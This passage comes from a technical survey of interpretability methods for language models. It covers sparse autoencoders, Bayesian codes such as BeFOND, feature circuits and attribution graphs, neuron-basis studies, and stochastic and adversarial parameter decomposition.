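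The advantage of sparse coding did not carry over to a language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 features, and had GPT-4o write explanations for 500 features per method. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for both the SAE and per-input sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP encoder. The researchers attribute sparse coding's low score to an implementation they had not optimised for this scale, and they have no explanation for the MLP's lead. A feature that is easy to describe may still be one that GPT-2 never uses, a long-standing worry about powerful encoders.

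### Adding a posterior to an SAE

A variational SAE is meant to recover the missing uncertainty. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each feature, and training samples the feature's strength from the normal distribution they define. A KL term penalises this distribution for differing from the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this design on a one-layer language model. Their SAEs had 2,048 features and kept the 256 largest strengths for each token. They trained 13 copies of most configurations.

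Public implementations fix the variance at 1 and don't sample. The KL term then reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \mu_i^2$$

which is an ordinary penalty on squared strengths. Once Baker and Li had matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, they could find no measurable difference between this "variational" SAE and a Top-K SAE with the same penalty. Such a model has the vocabulary of Bayesian inference but no uncertainty in its codes.

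When they turned sampling on and let the model learn its variances, reconstruction collapsed:

| Model | Share of activation variance explained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-K SAE | 0.900 |
| Variational SAE with sampling, small KL weight | 0.329 |
| The same without the KL term | 0.351 |

The main cause was the noise, not the prior. The 256th and 257th largest strengths typically differed by only 0.0001, while the smallest noise allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one trained model, the sets of features selected in two passes over the same token had an average overlap of 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random sets. JumpReLU did better but still lost accuracy, and at high noise levels it missed its target for the number of active features.

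These results are evidence against this combination of Gaussian noise and hard selection, not against probabilistic codes in general. The normal prior does not favor sparse codes, so all the sparsity had to come from Top-K. Baker and Li suggest making the choice of which features are present random, or using a prior with some of its probability at zero, such as spike-and-slab. They tested only one small model, at one layer, with an eighth of the features active on each token.

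### BeFOND

BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, makes presence the uncertain quantity and has no encoder. Each feature is absent or present, with a prior probability $\pi_i$, and the method approximates the posterior by giving each feature its own independent probability $r_i$. This is the same family of distributions that variational inference used for masks. When the noise is equal in all dimensions and the KL term has its standard weight of 1, the best approximation satisfies

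$$\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} = \ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[d_i^\top h - \frac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, r_j\Big]$$

The dot product $d_i^\top h$ is the direct evidence for the feature. The final sum, the explaining-away term, subtracts evidence that other probable features already account for. Each $r_i$ depends on the others, so BeFOND updates them repeatedly. On synthetic data, removing the interactions between features made the learned dictionary less accurate as the features overlapped more.

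The approximation can be badly overconfident. In the two-feature example, solving the equations gives probabilities of 0.001 for the first feature and 0.94 for the second, whereas the exact probabilities are 0.11 and 0.84. Under the exact posterior, the two features are very unlikely to be present together. Independent probabilities can't represent this dependence, just as they can't for two interchangeable components in a mask, so the approximation pushes the first feature's probability close to zero.

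The published implementation also departs from the equation by replacing the prior with the current estimate after each update. The original prior therefore serves mainly as a starting point, and the final probabilities depend on the number of updates. The researchers then counted a feature as active if its probability exceeded 0.5, so their tests show whether BeFOND finds useful features but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

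They trained BeFOND and three baselines on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 features. BatchTopK is a version of Top-K that selects the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, and the Matryoshka version also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The third baseline used variational inference too, but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser. For the largest dictionary, the average scores were:

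| Method | Accuracy using one feature | Accuracy using five features | AUC using five features | Selective editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.860 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.859 | 0.743 |
| Variational baseline | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.685 |

The first three columns show how well the best one or five features identify a concept, averaged over 113 tasks. AUC measures how well the features rank examples with the concept above those without it. Selective editing tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

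BeFOND's clearest advantage is in selective editing, where it led at every dictionary size. Its lead in recognising concepts is small, and BatchTopK had the best five-feature AUC at every size. The variational baseline scored below BatchTopK on every measure, so approximating a posterior isn't enough to produce better features.

BeFOND's rule for learning the dictionary may account for part of the difference. An ordinary gradient averages over all inputs, so a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 is learned about 100 times more slowly than one active on one token in 100. BeFOND rescales the updates, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that this removes the disadvantage for rare features when the prior matches the inferred codes closely enough.

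The researchers also emphasise how little training data BeFOND needs. It matched the one-feature accuracy of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, after about 6 million tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But BatchTopK reached almost the same accuracy as Gemma Scope with 50 million tokens (0.773 against 0.7735), so most of the reduction in data doesn't come from Bayesian inference. All the newly trained models also relied on an activation rescaling that the researchers had fitted on 500 million tokens. And BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same amount of training data.

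### Whether separate runs find the same features

Even a perfect code describes an activation only in terms of one dictionary, and another training run may produce a different dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two dictionaries are by pairing their features one to one, so that the paired directions are as similar as possible, and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The average is 1 if the dictionaries are identical up to order, sign and scale.

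They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, using different random starts. Top-K SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80. This is close to a best case, because the researchers had chosen the settings of each type of SAE to maximise it. They cite earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as little as 30% of their features. Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active:

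| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how closely the explanations of the two features in each pair agreed, and these pairs averaged 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. The remaining 17% of features had no close counterpart in the other run.

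In theory, the dictionary can be identifiable even when it has more features than dimensions. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt requires perfect reconstruction, exactly the right sparsity, and a dictionary in which different sparse codes always produce different activations. It also requires data that cover a particular set of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ codes, where $N$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 codes. A Top-K SAE recovered such a dictionary with a similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. But for 16,384 features, even with only 2 active, the theorem would require about $4 \times 10^{16}$ codes. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, so the theorem can't guarantee that their features are unique.

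SAEs from different runs can also match the true features more closely than they match each other. In another synthetic test, SAEs with 160 features, trained on data with 80 true features, had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because the extra features could differ between runs. When the SAEs had 80 features and the data had 800, similarity was lower, at 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between SAEs.

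Klindt and colleagues suggest that poor inference by the encoder may be one reason features differ between runs. Dictionary size and feature frequency also matter.

### Uncertainty about codes, dictionaries and circuits

The distribution $p(z \mid h, D)$ describes uncertainty about the code when the dictionary is known. BeFOND approximates this distribution, and the 11% in the two-feature example is a probability of this kind. More training data would not reduce that 11%, because the token would still have only one activation vector.

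Uncertainty about the dictionary is a distribution $p(D \mid h_1, \dots, h_n)$ over possible sets of features, given all the activations in the training data. More data can narrow it. None of the methods above computes this distribution. Comparing training runs gives a rough impression of it, but the share of runs that find a feature isn't its posterior probability, as with repeated mask fits. The two uncertainties are also hard to combine because features have no fixed labels. "Feature 17 is present" has no shared meaning across dictionaries until their features are matched, and some features have no match.

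Neither distribution gives the probability that a feature belongs to a circuit. The formula for $p(z \mid h, D)$ includes the activation and the dictionary but nothing about later layers. If two networks had identical early layers but only one used a given feature later on, both would have the same early activations, dictionary and presence probabilities. The feature could belong to a circuit only in the network that used it.

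In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, a feature for shops might be present with a probability of 0.99 but have no influence on which name comes next, while a feature for repeated names might have a probability of only 0.6 but be essential to the behaviour. Estimating an inclusion probability requires hypotheses about which features the behaviour depends on, and evidence from changing those features and measuring the output. The features also need to stay the same between runs, because Song and colleagues warn that any circuit built from shifting features is hard to validate.

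## Circuits built from sparse features

Researchers find out which features a behaviour depends on by treating the features as parts of the network and intervening on them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) writes each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The sum equals the original activation, so rewriting the network in this form doesn't change its output.

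### Features and errors as nodes

The computation graph then has a node for every feature and every error vector at each token position. Marks and colleagues built such graphs for two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs on the attention layers, the MLP layers and the residual stream. They estimated each node's effect with attribution patching. For a feature, the estimate is

$$\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\; v_i^\top \nabla_x m$$

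where $f_i$ is the feature's strength on each of the two prompts, $v_i$ is its direction, $m$ is the metric and $\nabla_x m$ is the metric's gradient with respect to the activation $x$. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has a strength of 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and the metric rises by 0.7 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect is 1.4. These estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, much as EAP-IG does.

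They averaged each node's effect over the examples and kept the nodes whose absolute effect exceeded a threshold. They used a second threshold to select the edges. Both thresholds apply to effect sizes, so the result is one circuit without probabilities.

The test behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Circuits built from sparse features needed about 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. These figures exclude the first third of each circuit, where components respond to particular words that differed between the training and test sentences.

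The feature circuits also relied partly on error nodes, each of which contains a whole vector of activation that the features don't explain. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the models, while removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

Marks and colleagues also examined some circuits by hand. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", they describe two routes to the matching verb. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote verbs that agree with it. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to that point. To keep the circuits small enough to inspect, the researchers chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description may be accurate but leaves out most of the behaviour.

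### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. To correct this, the researchers used a procedure they call SHIFT. They found the classifier's feature circuit, read examples of text that activated each feature, and zeroed out the features they judged irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma.

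They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Change to the classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
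|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Remove random features | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrain on the original data | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Remove neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
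| Train on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT came close to matching training on balanced data, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Since removing random features had no effect, this is good evidence that the chosen features carry the gender cue, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is complete or unique. An existing method that classifies biographies only by their similarity to a set of concepts also did well on Gemma, with 86.7% accuracy for the worst group.

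### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, but a signal from one feature to another may pass through MLPs. An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. A transcoder avoids this by learning sparse features that predict the MLP's output from its input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* used SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2 small to make the effects of features on each other linear.

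Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature receives its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ is the vector of feature strengths at layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output there is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the matrices $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ are learned. The researchers trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

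The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The replacement model's errors accumulate from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on the others) and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

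The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, $t$ might receive 0.8 from one feature, 0.2 from another and 0.4 from an error node, for a total input of 1.4.

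The resulting attribution graph covers one prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main routes, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route leads to features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most direct and indirect influence on the output. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained share of behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. CIRCUS varies the thresholds used for this pruning.

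### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show how the prompt produced its contribution. In the example with a total input of 1.4, the error node supplies 0.4, or 29% of the feature's input. Error nodes make the local model accurate, but they don't explain the part of the computation they supply.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to direct attention. The omission would be serious for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where one group of heads makes the name movers attend less to "John". In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for queries and keys, the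 vectors that determine where a head attends.

The added errors guarantee an exact match between the two models on the original prompt, so the match isn't evidence that they work in the same way. To check the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed the original model's activations along feature directions and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

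### Masks over features in Gemma 9B

Scoring features separately can miss those that substitute for each other, such as A and B in the earlier three-component network. A mask trained as a whole would keep at least one of them, because removing both raises the loss.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, compares the two approaches. It uses only four SAEs, about ten layers apart in the residual stream, because everything that later layers use must pass through that stream. Training gradually pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, while a sparsity penalty limits the number of features. The mask is trained to match the full model's logit difference, which makes it harder for the mask to score well by solving the task differently from the full model.

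The report also leaves out error nodes, because they make bad dictionaries score well. A poor SAE reconstructs little of the activation, so its error node carries most of it, and a circuit can be faithful with very few nodes. An SAE that reconstructed nothing would give a perfectly faithful circuit with one node per location.

On all reported tasks, trained masks recovered more performance with fewer features than thresholded integrated gradients, the method of Marks and colleagues. The difference was large for Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary of ages, where the correct continuation is the error message "Traceback" if the name is missing. On this task, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the performance at every circuit size tested. The two methods were closer on subject-verb agreement.

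The Python circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the earlier occurrence was a key. This suggested that swapping the names and ages, so that "Ethan" appears in the dictionary but not as a key, would fool the model. After the swap, Gemma gave "Traceback" a probability of only 7.8% and "1", the first digit of an age, 66%. Correctly predicting behavior on a new kind of prompt supports a mechanism more strongly than faithfulness on the prompts used to find it.

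Because the SAEs are placed at only four depths, these circuits show which information the model depends on at those depths, but not which component computes it. They also become large for indirect objects, because each name requires a feature in every SAE it passes through.

Ten masks trained with different sparsity penalties were almost perfectly nested, with nearly every feature of a smaller circuit also present in the larger ones. Separate training runs don't guarantee nesting, so this is some evidence that the circuits are stable. But the experiment varied only the penalty, so it would not reveal an equally good circuit that training reaches from a different starting point.

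### Neurons or learned features

Marks and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were large, which supported the view that neurons are poor units for building circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons use the wrong neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, then mixes the results with a matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of this mixed output, which have no special role in the computation. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons before mixing, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

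With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat sparser than neuron circuits. This advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to relevance patching, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed linear factor during the backward pass and needs only one such pass, instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. The SAE circuits offered no better trade-off between size and faithfulness than the neuron circuits, even though they could include error nodes.

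That result is about sparsity, but a sparse circuit can still be hard to understand. Three research projects in late 2026 address the meaning of neurons more directly.

- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.
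- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study, tested another Qwen model, which sends each token to a few specialised "expert" MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. From a neuron's written description, a judge model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its effect is the same.

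In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Learned features still have advantages over neurons. In Pythia, human raters found SAE features significantly easier to interpret than neurons, although the comparison used neurons in the broad sense that Arora and colleagues criticise. Features can also describe the residual stream and the attention outputs, which have no natural neurons. Far fewer features than neurons are active at once, with about a hundred per token in the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues. They consider the gain in clarity worth the extra training, but accept that the rest of their method also works with neurons.

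By contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but the number rises. This pseudonymous post carries less weight than the other studies, though it covers 23 models. The smaller number of features also comes with a larger error. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting a single SAE from that time usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

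In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from fully decomposing networks into interpretable components towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

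### A posterior within one decomposition

The choice of units matters for Bayesian inference because a decomposition fixes the set of possible circuits, and a posterior only ranks the circuits within that set. Let $D$ be the decomposition, whether it consists of SAE features, neurons or components of the weights. The generalised posterior over masks then depends on $D$:

$$P_\beta(m \mid E, D) \propto P(m \mid D)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta L_D(m)\big)$$

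where $E$ stands for the results of the ablations and $L_D(m)$ is the loss under mask $m$. Marks and colleagues threshold effect sizes, Ameisen and colleagues compute linear contributions, and the Gemma report optimises a single mask, so none of them computes this distribution. Anyone who did would obtain probabilities that hold only for the chosen $D$. If the mechanism uses a property that $D$ doesn't separate from others, no amount of ablation data can single it out.

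The danger appears in a simplified version of the biography classifier that relies only on whether the person is a woman. One dictionary has separate features for "woman" and "nurse", while another merges them into a "female nurse" feature whose direction is halfway between the two. The test data contain only male professors and female nurses. The loss is 0 if the gender cue remains and 1 if it doesn't, $\beta = 10$, and every feature has a prior inclusion probability of 0.1.

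| Dictionary | Feature | Posterior inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Woman | 0.9996 |
| Separate | Nurse | 0.1 |
| Merged | Female nurse | 0.9996 |

With the merged dictionary, a researcher would be almost certain that the circuit contains a feature about nurses, although the classifier ignores profession. The calculation is correct for the merged feature, but the error in the dictionary leads to a false conclusion about the mechanism. If the loss is a sum over biographies, adding more biographies of the same kind would make the researcher even more certain. SHIFT would also fail here, because removing gender would remove profession too.

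### A joint model of dictionary and circuit

A joint model would treat the dictionary as uncertain too. With $A$ for the recorded activations, it could take the form

$$P(D, m \mid A, E) \propto P(D)\; p(A \mid D)\; P(m \mid D)\; \exp\!\big(-\beta L_D(m)\big)$$

The factor $p(A \mid D)$ comes from the sparse coding model and measures how well the dictionary explains the activations, averaged over possible codes. Summing the joint distribution over dictionaries gives probabilities that account for both kinds of uncertainty.

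In the classifier example, the ablations favour neither dictionary, because the prior times the exponential adds up to the same total for both. If the dictionaries are also equally probable given the activations, the probability that the circuit carries information about nursing is 0.5 × 0.9996 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The figure of 0.9996 overstates this probability because it relies on only one of the dictionaries.

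The activations would usually favour one dictionary over the other. Suppose each feature has a 10% prior chance of being present, the noise variance is 0.1, and only the best-fitting code for each person counts. The activations for each female nurse then favour the merged dictionary by 10 to 1, because it needs one active feature instead of two. The activations for each male nurse, and for each woman who isn't a nurse, favour the separate dictionary by about 11 to 1, because the merged feature can't reconstruct those activations well. On the classifier's training data, the joint model would assign high probability to the wrong dictionary. Correcting this would require more varied text.

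Error nodes would also cause trouble here. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.1, a circuit that needs five features has a prior weight of $0.1^5$, while one with a single error node has a weight of 0.1. If both work, the ablation term favours a dictionary that reconstructs nothing by 10,000 to 1. The joint model would have to leave out error nodes or rely on $p(A \mid D)$ to outweigh this advantage.

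The calculation would take a great deal of computing power. Marks and colleagues use SAEs with 32,768 features for the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, so each dictionary alone contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers. For each setting of those numbers there are about $10^{9864}$ possible masks. A researcher could approximate the calculation roughly by training ten sets of dictionaries and sampling masks for each. But the Gemma report calculates that a model with 80 layers needs 240 SAEs to cover every attention layer, MLP layer and residual-stream position, so ten sets would require 2,400 SAEs. The researcher would then have to match features across the sets before averaging their inclusion probabilities, and Song and colleagues found that 17% of features had no close match even between two runs of the same method.

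Using neurons doesn't require learning a dictionary, because the network itself defines them. But a neuron may have more than one role. If it has two, a mask can only keep both or remove both, and we can't tell from the neuron's inclusion probability which one the behaviour depends on.

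## Sparse decomposition of weights

Splitting a neuron's weights into parts might separate two of its roles, which a mask over whole neurons can't do. Parameter decomposition extends this idea to a whole network by writing its weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The learning coefficient reflects weight changes that are harmless across a whole dataset, whereas parameter decomposition looks for parts that can be removed without harm on some inputs but not on others.

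### Three aims and a code length

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ with three properties:

1. They add up to the original weights, so $\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$.
2. On each input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
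3. Each is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

The simplest matrix has rank one and takes the form $UV^\top$. It measures how much of its input lies along the direction $V$ and outputs that amount of the direction $U$. (The paper calls the first property faithfulness, but it concerns the weights, whereas the faithfulness of a circuit concerns behaviour.)

The second and third aims come from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state. To describe what the network does on an input $x$, someone could list the active parts and how much each contributes. The length of this list is

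$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha R_c\big)$$

where $\log_2 C$ bits identify a part, $R_c$ is the total rank of its matrices, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for each unit of rank. With 1,024 parts and $\alpha = 8$, five active parts of rank one cost 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits. Stating a contribution for all 1,024 parts would take 8,192.

The formula also determines which pieces belong together. If an input uses two rank-one pieces, they take 36 bits as separate parts and 26 as a single part of rank two. But if it uses only one of them, the merged part still takes 26 bits, compared with 18 for the separate piece. For two equally common pieces, merging uses fewer bits if more than about 62% of the inputs that use one also use the other. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would merge everything back into the original network, while a very large $\alpha$ would keep every piece separate.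 The researcher chooses $\alpha$, so the network alone doesn't determine how finely it is divided.

Ranks and counts have no useful gradients, so APD trains on approximations. It estimates each part's effect from gradients, runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts, and trains them to match the original output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each part needs as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on how many parts the researcher allows to be active. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients for single examples instead of the weights.

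### Removing parts in any combination

The first two aims allow spurious solutions. For example, a network with a single weight of 1 can be split into parts of 1, 1 and −1. If a researcher marks the first part as active on English text and the second as active on computer code, the one active part reproduces the output exactly on every input, even though the network treats English and code the same way. Scaling down both inactive parts by the same factor would not expose the problem, because on English text these are the second and third parts, which cancel. Removing only the third part would expose it, because the remaining parts add up to a weight of 2.

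Braun and colleagues therefore want a stricter condition that requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the inactive parts is wholly or partly removed. Checking every combination is impossible, and APD's gradient estimates are only a rough substitute.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, test the condition with random ablations. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

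$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where the number of subcomponents can exceed the number of rows or columns. Training then repeats these steps:

1. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on the current input.
2. SPD draws $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$.
3. It multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the resulting weights, and compares the output with the original.
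4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the difference. Two penalties apply, one for high importances ($\sum_c g_c^p$) and one for subcomponents that don't add up to the original weights.

With $g = 0.3$, draws of 0, 0.5 and 1 give masks of 0.3, 0.65 and 1, and the mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1. An importance of 0.3 therefore means that the output should stay the same when the subcomponent has anywhere from 30% to 100% of its original strength. At $g = 1$ the subcomponent has to stay at full strength, and at $g = 0$ the output should stay the same at any strength from zero to full.

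Keeping the subcomponent with a probability of 0.3 would be a different test, because the subcomponent would be absent in 70% of runs and at full strength in the rest. With a probability of 0 it would always be absent, so training would never check whether its presence does harm. But in SPD, a subcomponent with $g = 0$ is present at a random strength in almost every run. In the one-weight network, this exposes the false distinction between English and code. On English text the total weight becomes $1 + r_2 - r_3$, which averages 1 but has a mean squared error of 1/6, whereas a single part with a weight of 1 has no such error.

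Hard concrete masks can also take intermediate values, but training them means finding one setting that works, whereas an importance below 1 defines a range of settings that must all work.

### Adversarial masks

A low average loss over random draws can hide rare combinations of mask values that break the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore add masks optimised to make the output as wrong as possible, with values between $g_c$ and 1. They call the method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

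VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. A single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated mechanisms, and the importance penalty does not discourage this if the mechanisms are active on different tokens. The extra penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch. This expression equals 25.4 for one subcomponent with $s=8$, but sums to 18.6 for two with $s=4$ each. The researchers justify the logarithm by description length, since a frequently used subcomponent needs more precise weights, but they chose this form largely by experiment.

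VPD divided the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had more than a negligible average importance. The model used about 205 subcomponents at each token position. The table compares versions of the model by how well they predict text. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss as each version.

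| Weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0$ | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents marked as important therefore account for much of the model's behaviour, but the remaining error is far from trivial.

Robustness was also limited, with the KL divergence from the original model reaching 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a network with many superposed circuits, each unused circuit adds a little noise, and an adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise cancels the rest. They have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

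The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently, when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, so it seems to be more than an artefact of their settings. The directions were less stable. The best-matching vectors from different training runs had an average similarity of 0.48 for $U$ and 0.52 for $V$, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way on single layers reached 0.81.

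### What the subcomponents do

Two subcomponents in the second attention layer, each spread across several heads, together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. A circuit made of whole heads couldn't isolate this behaviour from the heads' other functions.

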